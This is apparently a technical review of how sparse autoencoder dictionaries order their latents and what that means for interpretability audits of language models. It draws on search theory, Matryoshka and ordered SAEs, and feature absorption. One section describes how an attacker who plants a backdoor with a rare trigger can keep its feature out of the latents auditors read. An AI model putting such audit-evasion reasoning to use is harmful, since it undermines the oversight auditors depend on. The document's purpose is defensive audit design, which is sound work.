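Neural networks represent rare features more readily than these codes do. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the effect of adding one more feature to a toy network that already has a dimension for each of $m$ features, so that the new feature must share a dimension. If $n$ independent features each fire with a small probability $E/n$, the gain from the extra feature is of order $E/n$. The two features that share a dimension interfere only on tokens where both fire, so the loss from interference is of order $E^2/n^2$, which is much smaller. Adding the feature is therefore always a net benefit in this model. Importance still limits what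 a network keeps. In a toy model that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, the most important features can get a whole dimension, a middle band gets fractions, and the network drops the rest.

A model may well represent a rare feature that an optimal short code would omit, and an auditor has good reason to look for it. But the gain from adding a feature is still roughly proportional to how often it fires, so a dictionary ordered by that gain will place the rare feature late, if it includes it at all.

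### Weighting errors by harm

The threshold depends on counting all errors equally. Suppose instead that each error counts in proportion to the damage it can hide. One feature is active on 1 token in 100 and does 1 unit of damage each time. Another is active on 1 token in 10 million and does 1 million units each time. The table shows what happens over a million tokens if the description omits one of them.

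| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from omitting it | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Damage per occurrence | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Damage left undescribed | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Bits to record it exactly | 80,800 | 2.5 |

A harm-weighted order puts the rare feature first because it is ten times as important as the common one when measured by damage, even though the common one is 100,000 times as important when measured by the number of errors.

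In the bottom row, the common feature removes only about three times as many errors per bit as the rare one, because the rare feature needs so few bits. If bits were the only constraint, the rare feature would be nearly competitive even without weights. A dictionary with a fixed number of latents puts rare features at a greater disadvantage, since each feature takes up one latent however rarely it fires.

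Weighted codes have thresholds too. *Storage Space Allocation Strategy for Digital Data with Message Importance* (2020) divides limited storage among items to minimise an importance-weighted error. The result is another form of water-filling, in which items of very low importance get no space. Weighting changes which features fall below the threshold, but this helps only if the weights are right.

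One line of research avoids having to judge harm by treating rarity itself as importance. She, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Importance of Small Probability Events in Big Data*, survey measures for detecting events such as fraud and network intrusion. One of them weights an event of probability $p$ by

$$p\,e^{(1-p)/p}$$

A compression scheme based on this measure gives rare events longer codewords. *Information Measure Similarity Theory* (2019) develops a related theory of distortion aimed at keeping as many rare events as possible. An auditor could compute such weights from firing rates alone.

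But most rare things are harmless. In the four-symbol example, the formula gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ weights of about 1.2, 3.1 and 890, while the weight of $d$ has more than 430 digits. If applied to a dictionary, it would rank the rarest latents first, whatever they represented, and an auditor would spend the budget on obscure surnames and misprints. Rarity is a sensible proxy for importance in fraud detection because most customers are honest and fraud is unusual by nature. A harmful feature in a language model may be rare, but its rarity does little to distinguish it from thousands of other rare features.

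### Knowing the weights in advance

Weighting latents by harm is a circular way to plan an audit, because the auditor must know what a latent does before examining it. An auditor who already had correct weights for all the latents would have little left to discover.

The usual reply is that a rough estimate is enough. A language model can label every latent with little effort and flag the ones that might be harmful, and the auditor can then read those closely. This first pass can be wrong about any particular latent, as long as it flags dangerous latents at a higher rate than harmless ones. The table assumes a dictionary of 10,000 latents, one of them dangerous, and an auditor who reads 100 of the flagged latents at random.

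| Chance of flagging the dangerous latent | Share of harmless latents flagged | Chance that the auditor reads the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 0% | 2% | 0% |

The top row is a fortyfold improvement on random reading, which would succeed 1% of the time. In the next row, the first pass recognises danger just as well but raises ten times as many false alarms, which removes most of the benefit. In the bottom row, the dangerous latent has an innocent-looking label, so the first pass excludes it and the auditor would do better to ignore the flags.

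My one qualification to the reply is that it avoids the circularity only for dangers that leave some trace in a label that is easy to obtain. For other dangers, the estimated weights can make the search worse while the auditor grows more confident.

 

Search theorists study a formal version of this problem. The best search plan depends on the searcher's beliefs about where the target is. According to *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), such a plan maximises the subjective chance of detection at every moment, which may differ from the true chance. Nobody has yet found a general plan that maximises the true chance at every moment.

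### Reading latents as a search

Suppose an auditor can read 100 of 10,000 latents and the dangerous one is at rank 8,000. If they read from the top, they won't find it within the budget, because reaching it would take 8,000 readings, or 400 hours at three minutes each. They would have a 1% chance of finding it by reading 100 latents at random.

The example assumes a bad rank, so it can't settle whether orders are useful in general. If an auditor can read $k$ of $n$ latents, an order beats chance when

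$$P(\text{the dangerous latent is among the first } k) > \frac{k}{n}$$

Here the right-hand side is 1%. An order that puts the dangerous latent in the top 100 in 5% of cases is five times as good as chance, but it still fails in the other 95%.

An order helps an audit only if it places dangerous latents among those the auditor has time to read. If an order places the dangerous latent at a uniformly random rank between 101 and 5,000, the latent's average rank is about 2,550, compared with 5,000 for a random order, so the order looks informative. But an auditor who follows it and can read only 100 latents will never find the dangerous one. A correlation between rank and danger over the whole dictionary is therefore weak evidence that an order will help a short audit.

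The best order for a limited budget has been known since the 1960s. Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, considers an object in one of several boxes. Searching a box has a cost and may overlook the object, and the searcher wants the best chance of finding it without overspending. The answer is to make every search whose chance of success per unit of cost exceeds some cutoff $r$, with the cutoff set so that the searches use up the budget. Kadane's underlying theorem holds for very general measures, so damage can multiply probability. For an audit, the rule is to make the $j$th reading of latent $i$ if

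$$\frac{\pi_i\, v_i\, \alpha_i^{\,j-1}(1-\alpha_i)}{c_i} > r$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that latent $i$ is dangerous, $v_i$ the damage it would do, $\alpha_i$ the chance of missing the danger in a reading, and $c_i$ the time a reading takes.

For example, suppose latent A has a 1% chance of being dangerous, would do \$1,000 of damage, and takes 3 minutes to read. Latent B has a 0.1% chance, would do \$100,000 of damage, and takes 20 minutes. An auditor misses half of all dangers on each reading. A first reading prevents an expected \$2.50 of damage per minute for B and \$1.67 for A. A second reading of B prevents \$1.25 per minute, so the auditor should read B, then A, then B again before rereading A.

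Kadane notes that searching in order of this ratio gives the best chance of success at any budget, provided the searcher may leave the last search partly done. Being optimal at every budget is also the goal of successive refinement in coding. If the auditor must finish every reading they start, choosing the best set becomes what Alpern and Lee (2018), in *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit*, call a "classic Knapsack problem", but the difference is slight when one reading takes minutes and the budget is 100 hours. The same order also minimises the expected time to find the object. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, traces this result through several independent discoveries.

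So a search order can be good at every stopping point if the auditor knows the quantities in the ratio. Sorting features by firing rate or by reconstruction does not estimate $\pi_i$ or $v_i$.

### A hider who knows the order

In Kadane's search problem, the object does not react to the search. But an attacker who plants a backdoor in a model (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger) may know how auditors rank latents. If the auditors always read the top 100, the attacker only needs to keep the backdoor's feature out of the top 100. If latents are ranked by firing rate, this takes no special effort, because a feature that fires only on a phrase hardly anyone types will rank low.

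Gal and Casas (2014), in *Succession of hide–seek and pursuit–evasion at heterogeneous locations*, solve a game of this kind. A hider picks one of $n$ places and a searcher looks in $k$ of them. If the searcher looks in the right place $i$, the hider is caught with probability $p_i$. Clémençon, Alpern and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-intuitive prey strategies against predators with finite budget in a search game*, restate the solution. With

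$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/p_i}$$

the searcher's chance of winning, when both sides play as well as they can, is $k\lambda$ or the smallest $p_i$, whichever is lower.

If reading the right latent always reveals the danger, every $p_i$ is 1 and the value is $k/n$, or 1% for 100 readings among 10,000 latents. The searcher can guarantee this value by reading latents at random, and the hider can prevent the searcher from doing better by choosing a place at random. No order beats random reading against a hider who can choose any rank and knows the searcher's method.

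Random reading need not be uniform. Suppose half of the latents are easy, meaning a reading always exposes danger in them, and half are difficult, meaning a reading exposes it only half the time. The auditor should then read each difficult latent with probability 1.33% and each easy one with probability 0.67%, which makes the chance of catching the hider 0.67% everywhere. Beyond 7,500 readings, more reading doesn't improve the guarantee, because the hider can pick a difficult latent and escape half the time even when it is read. To improve it further, the auditor would need better ways of recognising danger.

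Targets can also differ in value. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014) study organisations such as hospitals, which audit employees' access to private records, in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*. The auditor commits to a random inspection policy, and the adversary, who knows the policy, attacks the most rewarding target. For example, an auditor might have one inspection for two targets, worth 3 and 1 to an attacker who gains nothing if the attacked target is inspected. Inspecting the first target 75% of the time and the second 25% leaves an expected gain of 0.75 on either one. Inspecting each half the time would leave an expected gain of 1.5 on the first. Their full model also lets the auditor set a punishment, which could deter a person who plants a backdoor but would not affect a feature that arises by accident in training.

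Most features arise without anyone choosing their rank, so the fully adversarial result is too pessimistic for them. An auditor who partly trusts an order can mix it with random reading. *Search Games with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou, 2024) works out the best trade-off for a searcher with an unreliable prediction of the target's location. The searcher tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to search the predicted places first or last, then searches each group in random order.

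With 10,000 latents that take equal effort to read and a prediction that the danger is among 1,000 of them, a searcher who reads those 1,000 first needs about 500 readings on average if the prediction is right and 5,500 if it is wrong. A searcher who ignores the prediction needs about 5,000 either way. Trusting the prediction therefore looks worthwhile, but only for someone who will keep reading until the target turns up. An auditor who stops after 100 readings, all among the predicted latents, has a 10% chance of success if the prediction is right and none if it is wrong. Splitting the readings equally between the two groups gives the auditor a 0.56% chance if the prediction is wrong, but halves the chance to 5% if it is right.

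### Features that the sample never contains

All of these rules assume that the dangerous feature has a latent somewhere in the dictionary and that the auditor can measure something about it. Very rare features can fail on both counts. If a feature is active once per billion tokens, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of 100,000 tokens is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.0001$$

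or 1 in 10,000. A 95% chance of seeing it even once requires about 3 billion tokens. Yet in a service that handles a trillion tokens a day, the same feature would be active about a thousand times a day.

In the small sample, the latent's firing rate and mean squared activation will almost certainly both be zero. Its behavioural effect will then be undefined, because that measure averages over tokens on which the latent is active. Zero firings in 100,000 tokens are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 3 in 100,000. A latent that fires once in a million tokens will usually look the same as one that fires once in a billion, so many latents tie at the bottom of the list and the sample can't rank them.

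The dictionary's training has the same limit. A training set of one billion tokens has a 37% chance of containing no example of the feature, and a single example is unlikely to be enough for the dictionary to learn a latent for it. If no latent represents the feature, auditors won't find it by reading the latents in any order.

Choosing which text to sample helps more than enlarging the sample. If an auditor can find passages in which the feature is active on 1 token in 1,000, 100,000 tokens of them will contain about 100 examples. But to find those passages, the auditor must already have some idea of what activates the feature.

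## How dictionaries are trained to put their latents in order

The idea of training each prefix of units to work without the later ones is nearly a decade older than the use of SAEs on language models. In its original setting, this training provably gives an ideal order, but the proof depends on a property that sparse dictionaries lack. The methods below all use reconstruction error to train the order, though some others use a task.

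### Nested dropout

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, trained autoencoders whose units come in order of importance. For each training example they drew a random number $k$ and switched off every unit after the $k$th, so the network had to rebuild its input from the first $k$ units alone. Let $\hat x_k$ be that reconstruction and $p_k$ the probability of drawing $k$. With $K$ units in total, the loss is

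$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k E_k, \qquad E_k = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x_k\rVert^2$$

Rippel and colleagues explain the order by rewriting this sum in terms of what each unit adds. Let $\Delta_i = E_{i-1} - E_i$ be the drop in error from adding unit $i$, where $E_0$ is the error with no units at all. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = E_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad w_i = p_i + p_{i+1} + \dots + p_K$$

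The weight $w_i$ is the chance that unit $i$ stays on. It falls along the list, so the loss is lower when the units that remove the most error come first. If $p_i$ is zero, units $i$ and $i+1$ have the same weight and their order doesn't affect the loss.

Rippel and colleagues prove that, for a linear network with orthonormal decoder directions, the only optimal solution is the principal components, ordered from largest variance to smallest. Their proof uses the fact that, for every $k$, the first $k$ principal components give the lowest error any $k$ directions can give. The ordered components therefore minimise every term in the sum at once, whatever the weights are.

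Late units are hard to train this way. Rippel and colleagues drew $k$ from a geometric distribution, so each unit's chance of staying on is a constant fraction of the previous unit's. With a factor of 0.9 and 100 units, the last unit is on in about 3 draws out of 100,000, so it hardly learns. They addressed this with unit sweeping, which freezes each early unit once it has settled and continues training the rest.

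A later version drops the random draw and adds up the losses for all prefixes at every step. *σ-PCA* (2023) describes this version as an extension of a 2002 method for ordering principal components. According to *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020), it may find the ordered solution efficiently when there are few units, but it fails to when there are many.

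### The price of nesting under sparsity

Principal components can be nested without making reconstruction worse, because all of them can be active on every input. An SAE uses only a few latents at a time, so the best small dictionary may not be the first part of the best large one.

Suppose the data consist of two equally common unit vectors, $u_1$ and $u_2$, 60 degrees apart, and that only one latent can be active at a time. A latent at an angle $\varphi$ to an input leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The best single latent lies halfway between the two vectors, 30 degrees from each, and has an error of $\sin^2 30^\circ = 0.25$. The best pair of latents is the two vectors themselves, with an error of zero. The halfway latent isn't in the best pair, so any ordered dictionary has more than the minimum error at size one or size two.

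| Order of latents | Error with the first latent | Error with both |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway direction, then $u_2$ | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $u_1$, then $u_2$ | 0.375 | 0 |

In the table, each input uses the available latent that fits it best. If both latents could be active at once and take negative values, the halfway direction followed by the perpendicular direction would give 0.25 and then 0, the best possible at both sizes. The sparsity limit therefore prevents an ideal order here, much as some data are not successively refinable.

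The halfway latent would also be hard to interpret. If $u_1$ stood for questions about treating poisoning and $u_2$ for plans to poison someone, the first latent on the auditor's list would respond equally to both. A short prefix can blend two concepts even when the model represents them separately.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE uses the nested loss with only a few prefix sizes. Let $M$ be the set of sizes. Bussmann and colleagues minimise

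$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary loss that helps to keep latents from going permanently silent. Instead of penalising activity, the encoder keeps only the largest activations in each batch, a design called BatchTopK, which holds the average number of active latents per token at a chosen value.

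Their main dictionaries have 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents take part in all five reconstructions, the next 4,096 in four, and the last 34,816 in only one. In the notation above, $w_i$ is 5 for every latent in the first group and falls by 1 with each later group, so the loss orders the groups but not the latents within them. An auditor with time for only 2,000 latents would stay inside the first group, where a latent's position doesn't indicate its importance.

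Latents in the first group fire much more often than those in the last. In a smaller dictionary of 36,864 latents, Bussmann and colleagues found that an average of 32 were active per token. Of these, 22 were among the first 2,304 latents and only 3 were among the last 18,432. An average latent in the first group therefore fires on about 0.95% of tokens and one in the last group on about 0.016%, roughly a sixtieth as often.

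Nested dictionaries are now available for models that auditors can download. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection's SAEs were trained with a Matryoshka loss and have up to 262,000 latents.

### Feature absorption

The main reason for nesting was feature absorption, as when the latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily". Ordinary training rewards absorption. Let $g$ and $h$ be orthogonal unit vectors, with $g$ the direction for female names and $h$ the direction for "Lily" in particular, and suppose the activation on "Lily" is $g + h$. Two latents along $g$ and $h$ reconstruct it exactly. But if the specific latent points along $g + h$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone. The general latent can then stay inactive, which leaves the error at zero with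 one fewer active latent.

Nesting makes absorption increase the loss. When the general latent is in the first of five groups and the specific one is in the last, absorption leaves the four smaller prefixes with no active latent for "Lily", and each has a squared error of 2. If the general latent fires, each has an error of 1. Absorption therefore adds 4 to the loss on that token, which is a large increase in exchange for one fewer active latent.

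Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using the first letters of words. They trained a simple classifier on the raw activations to find the direction for, say, "starts with S", and found the latents that represent the same letter. They then counted how often those latents were silent on S words while a latent for the particular word took over. These are the results for dictionaries with 40 active latents per token:

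| | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Nesting greatly reduced absorption with a small loss of accuracy, but took about 50% more training time. The language model predicted text about as well on activations rebuilt by either kind of dictionary, at least when many latents were active.

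Nesting also helped in other tests. In one, the researchers picked the most relevant latent for each of 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, professions and code, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every level of sparsity and beat all the other designs when few latents were active. Nesting also made it easier to remove concepts. Deleting the latents for one class hurt the classifier for that class while doing less damage to the others. However, Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage in models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know what the correct features are.

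The result depends on how much weight the small prefixes get. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added, the language model's predictions recovered to the BatchTopK level after a short training run, but absorption got worse. Using ten groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly further but made predictions and labels clearly worse.

With less absorption, an auditor can better judge what a latent represents from the examples that activate it. But first letters are an unusually clear-cut test, because every word has exactly one and anyone can check it. A concept such as deception has no agreed list of cases to compare a latent against.

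### When general latents replace specific ones

Researchers also use the word "absorption" for the opposite case, in which a general latent takes the place of the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this is cheaper. In their model, a family of features such as apple, banana and pear shares a parent direction $v$, and each member adds its own detail $r_i$ at strength $\alpha$. All these directions have length one and are at right angles. When a set $S$ of $k$ members is active, the activation is

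$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i$$

Suppose each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using $k$ specific latents costs $k\lambda$ and leaves no error. Using only the parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two active members and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues then suppose that Matryoshka training has already fixed the first latent to the parent direction. Each later latent only adds a detail, which reduces the error by $\alpha^2$ but adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it stays inactive whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2$, here 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an ordinary dictionary would use the two specific latents, for a total loss of 0.8, because the parent alone would give $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$. The nested dictionary would use the parent alone, because each added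 detail would raise its loss by $0.4 - 0.25 = 0.15$.

If this is right, nesting keeps general latents intact but loses specific ones sooner. An auditor might find a sound latent for chemistry while the latent for making a nerve agent never fires. This is consistent with the low absorption rates in Bussmann and colleagues' test. As Zhang and colleagues point out, that test counts the cases where a latent fails to fire when it should. It doesn't measure whether the specific latents are lost.

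The support for this analysis is uneven. On synthetic data, ordinary SAEs switched from specific latents to the parent close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues compared decoder directions across families of related words not used to develop the method. As predicted, decoder directions leaned less towards the parent direction in families with a higher estimated threshold, with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. But an earlier preregistered test of the latents that fired gave a correlation of +0.41, where the theory required −0.6 or lower. The researchers traced most of that result to differences in family size. The main tests on Pythia used ordinary SAEs, so the claim about nested SAEs rests mostly on theory and synthetic data.

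### Ordered SAEs and their theorem

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, went back to using every prefix, so that each latent would have its own rank. Their ordered SAE minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ord}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

where every $p_k$ is positive and $\tilde f(x)$ keeps the $m$ largest entries of $f(x)$ and sets the others to zero. The encoder chooses the active latents once, from the whole dictionary. A short prefix then gets whichever of them it happens to contain.

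The theory behind it builds on an existing uniqueness result. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most $m$ true directions, and every set of $2m$ or fewer of those directions is linearly independent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that, given enough varied data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and rebuild the data perfectly must contain the same directions, up to order and scale. Wang and colleagues claim that the ordered loss also determines the order. According to their theorem, if the strengths are never negative, every dictionary that minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ord}}$ is the true one, with its latents sorted by firing rate.

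The two vectors 60 degrees apart satisfy the theorem's conditions with $m = 1$, since they are not parallel. Let the one-latent prefix have 60% of the weight and the full dictionary 40%. In the true dictionary, latent 1 is active on $u_1$ and latent 2 on $u_2$. The one-latent prefix therefore has no active latent on $u_2$, so its error is 1 there and 0.5 on average. The 0.375 in the earlier table applies when latent 1 is also used for $u_2$, but here the encoder has already assigned $u_2$ to latent 2. Putting the halfway latent first and using it for both vectors instead gives an error of 0.25 at both sizes.

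$$\text{True dictionary: } 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.30$$

$$\text{Halfway latent: } 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.25$$

The halfway latent has the lower loss, so the theorem as stated is false. The mistake is in the lemma that any minimiser of the ordered loss also minimises the error of the full dictionary. Its proof relies on the claim that if the last latent is never active, removing it would lower the loss. In this example the second latent is never active, and removing it does not change the loss.

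Training favors the true pair if the one-latent prefix has less than half of the weight. In general, for two vectors at an angle $\theta$, the condition is $p_1 < 1 - \cos\theta$. This always holds at 90 degrees, but at 30 degrees it allows the one-latent prefix only 13% of the weight. In a longer dictionary, the outcome depends on how much weight falls on prefixes that contain the first latent of the pair but not the second. Two similar features are therefore fairly safe from blending when they are next to each other in the order, but not when they are far apart.

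The claim about firing rate fails separately, even where no blending occurs. Take two features at right angles that are never active together.

| Feature | Firing rate | Strength when active | Mean squared activation | Error left if it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B | 1% | 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Both orders reconstruct the data perfectly with two latents. With only the first latent, the error is B's 0.25 if A comes first and A's 0.10 if B comes first. The loss is therefore lower with B first for any positive weight on the one-latent prefix, even though A fires ten times as often. The last step of the proof assumes that the minimiser orders latents by firing rate, but the loss has no term for firing rate.

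A corrected, narrower version of the theorem requires that the true directions be at right angles, that at most one be active on any input, and that their mean squared activations all differ. The true directions are then the principal components of the data. Sorted by mean squared activation from largest to smallest, they give the lowest possible error at every prefix, so the ordered loss recovers them in that order. This is also the order of firing rate if all features are equally strong when active, or if the more frequent ones are stronger. If the theorem's conditions don't hold, training may still recover the true dictionary, but this isn't guaranteed.

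A latent's rank in such a dictionary mostly reflects how much squared activation it accounts for. A rare feature can rank high if it activates very strongly, but it will rank low if it activates weakly, even if it does a lot of damage.

### Ordered SAEs on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues first tested ordered SAEs on data with known features. They generated 100 random directions in 80 dimensions and 100,000 samples, each with five active directions. The frequency of activation fell steeply from the first direction to the last. They trained each design from ten different random starting points (seeds). To compare two dictionaries, they paired the latents to maximize average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. They measured agreement on order as the rank correlation between the two lists of positions.

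| Design | Similarity between seeds | Similarity to the true directions | Agreement with the true order | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAE recovers the true directions and their order much better. However, the strengths of all features in this test come from the same distribution, so ranking the features by firing rate gives the same order as ranking them by mean squared activation. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two the loss uses to order latents.

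The low reconstruction error surprised Wang and colleagues, because a restricted dictionary should rebuild the data no better than a free one. They ran a second test with 32 directions in 16 dimensions. The ordered, Matryoshka and ordinary top-$m$ designs all reached a similarity of about 0.9 to the true directions when frequencies were nearly equal. The ordered SAE still recovered some of the order, with a correlation of about 0.5, but its reconstruction error was higher than that of the unordered designs. It ordered the directions better than the other designs in both tests but recovered them more accurately only in the first.

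In the second test, they also found that a dictionary can fit rare features badly and still have a low squared error, because those features add so little to the total. They propose a measure that averages the error over features, so that each counts equally however often it occurs. This measure tracked recovery of the true directions much more closely than squared error did. But calculating it requires knowing the true features, so an auditor of a language model can't use it.

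### Whether the order recurs in language models

On Gemma-2-2b, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on layer 12 from nine seeds and compared all 36 pairs. Because the ordered SAEs had slightly higher reconstruction error, they chose training checkpoints where the error was similar. The ordered SAEs put their latents in a similar order across seeds, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. For Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes, the correlation was close to zero over the first 128 latents, which formed a single group, and then rose to around 0.5.

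The directions themselves were consistent between seeds only near the top of the order. Wang and colleagues compared longer and longer prefixes and found that the ordered SAEs' similarity between seeds started high, then dropped sharply. It fell below that of Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. Over the whole dictionary, the ordered SAEs were less consistent than either Matryoshka design.

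On Pythia-70M, the ordered SAEs were again more consistent than Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes, but the advantage ended sooner, at about the first 128 latents. These dictionaries were trained on layer 3, using two large text collections, the Pile and Dolma. Both measures were a further 0.1 to 0.2 lower when a dictionary trained on the Pile was compared with one trained on Dolma.

When two ordered SAEs started from the same seed but trained on different text, their orders agreed almost perfectly and their similarity was 0.8 over the full dictionary. This result is much weaker than it looks, because Wang and colleagues found that the order of a trained dictionary had hardly moved from its starting point. They suspect that the late latents had barely changed during training, which is a long-standing problem with nested dropout, and they did not use unit sweeping in these runs. An auditor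 who reached the bottom of such a list might be reading directions that are still close to random.

The same problem complicates a test of completeness. Wang and colleagues took latents from a dictionary of 65,536 and added them one at a time to a dictionary of 4,096. If a latent improved the reconstruction, they counted it as new information that the small dictionary had missed. The share of new latents was 74% for BatchTopK SAEs, 53% for Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes and 34% for ordered SAEs. They conclude that the small ordered dictionary is more complete. But a barely trained latent would also fail to improve the reconstruction, so the lower figure may partly reflect poorly trained latents late in the large dictionary's order. Even if it doesn't, about a third of the large dictionary's latents carry information that the small one lacks.

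SAEs can be consistent between seeds without ordering their latents. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.80 for unordered SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, also on language-model activations. They also find that consistency depends on how often a feature occurs, and that closely matched latents tend to get similar written explanations. Similar directions matter more than similar ranks for carrying an auditor's labels over to a new dictionary.

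In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) asked which early latents remain useful when training starts again. They began with a Matryoshka SAE of about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and scored the latents in its smallest prefix by their estimated influence on the model's next-token loss. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score, copied only those latents' encoder directions into a new SAE, and trained everything else from scratch. They ran seven rounds of selection and retraining, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds.

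Martin-Linares and Ling copied the encoder directions from round to round, so the 197 latents are directions that later dictionaries kept using when given them, not independent rediscoveries. That is still informative, because when they gave the new SAE 197 random directions instead, it almost stopped using them during training. Few directions carried over with 20 to 80 active latents per token, but many did with 160 or 320. The stable core that an auditor would read first therefore depends partly on sparsity, a training setting unrelated to safety.

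### Sorting a finished dictionary

Sorting after training costs much less, because it needs no retraining, and each latent keeps its meaning.

Peter and Søgaard tried this on dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents for an early layer of Gemma-2-2b. Mean squared activation, like firing rate, fell roughly as a power law of rank, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27, and dropped faster than the law predicts at the bottom of the list. If it fell exactly in proportion to 1/rank, the first 2,000 of 65,000 latents would account for about 70% of the total. Reading the first 3% of a sorted dictionary can therefore cover most of its activity.

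In these tests, sorting by mean squared activation beat sorting by firing rate, which ignores strength, as features A and B above illustrate.

Training for order still did better than sorting. Peter and Søgaard compared the sorted dictionaries with a Matryoshka SAE with three prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. The Matryoshka SAE had lower reconstruction error at every prefix size. Sorting its latents improved it further, as one would expect if the loss doesn't order the latents within each group. Drawing the prefix sizes at random during training also helped in their tests, but Bussmann and colleagues found that random sizes did about as well as fixed ones or slightly worse.

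Both methods work less well when the prefix is a small part of a large dictionary. With a prefix of 16,000 latents, a sorted dictionary of 32,000 beat both the sorted and Matryoshka versions of a 65,000-latent dictionary. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary spreads one feature over several latents, so a short prefix keeps only some of them. An auditor who can examine only a few latents may get a better overview from the top of a medium-sized dictionary than from the top of a very large one.

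Peter and Søgaard also had Llama-3.1-70B label the latents. In the Matryoshka SAE, the average label score (the correlation between predicted and real activity) was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost, so the labels were least accurate for the latents that an auditor is least likely to check by hand. Peter and Søgaard suggest that the nested loss moves the most meaningful features to the front. Averaged over the whole dictionary, the Matryoshka SAE's latents scored lower than those of ordinary SAEs, although Bussmann and colleagues, using a different scoring method, found the two about equal.

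## Experiments on whether the order tracks behaviour

An order that mostly follows squared activation helps an auditor only if the top latents also affect the model's behaviour, and experiments so far only partly support that they do. In controlled tests, networks rely fully on some features that account for very little variance. Orders track behaviour much better when the training objective includes the behaviour.

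### Ablation and gradients

The direct way to measure a latent's effect is ablation, or subtracting its contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation and seeing how the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues used a variant called an interchange intervention, which replaces the latent's value with its value on a different input. Ablating latents one at a time requires a separate run for each and misses interactions between them. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account of $n$ components would require testing all $2^n$ subsets.

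Gradient-based attribution estimates every effect at once. Let $L$ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the next token, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the activation. Then

$$L(x) - L(x - f_i d_i) \;\approx\; f_i(x)\; g^\top d_i$$

Computing $g$ takes one forward and one backward pass, and each latent's estimate then takes one multiplication. The estimate extrapolates linearly from the local slope, so it fails when the output is nonlinear between the latent's actual value and zero, as three invented outputs illustrate.

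| Output | Current values | Drop predicted by the gradient | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(f, 1)$ | $f = 3$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\max(0,\ 10f - 29)$ | $f = 3$ | 30 | 1 |
| $\min(f_1 + f_2,\ 1)$ | $f_1 = f_2 = 1$ | 0 for each | 0 for each, 1 for both together |

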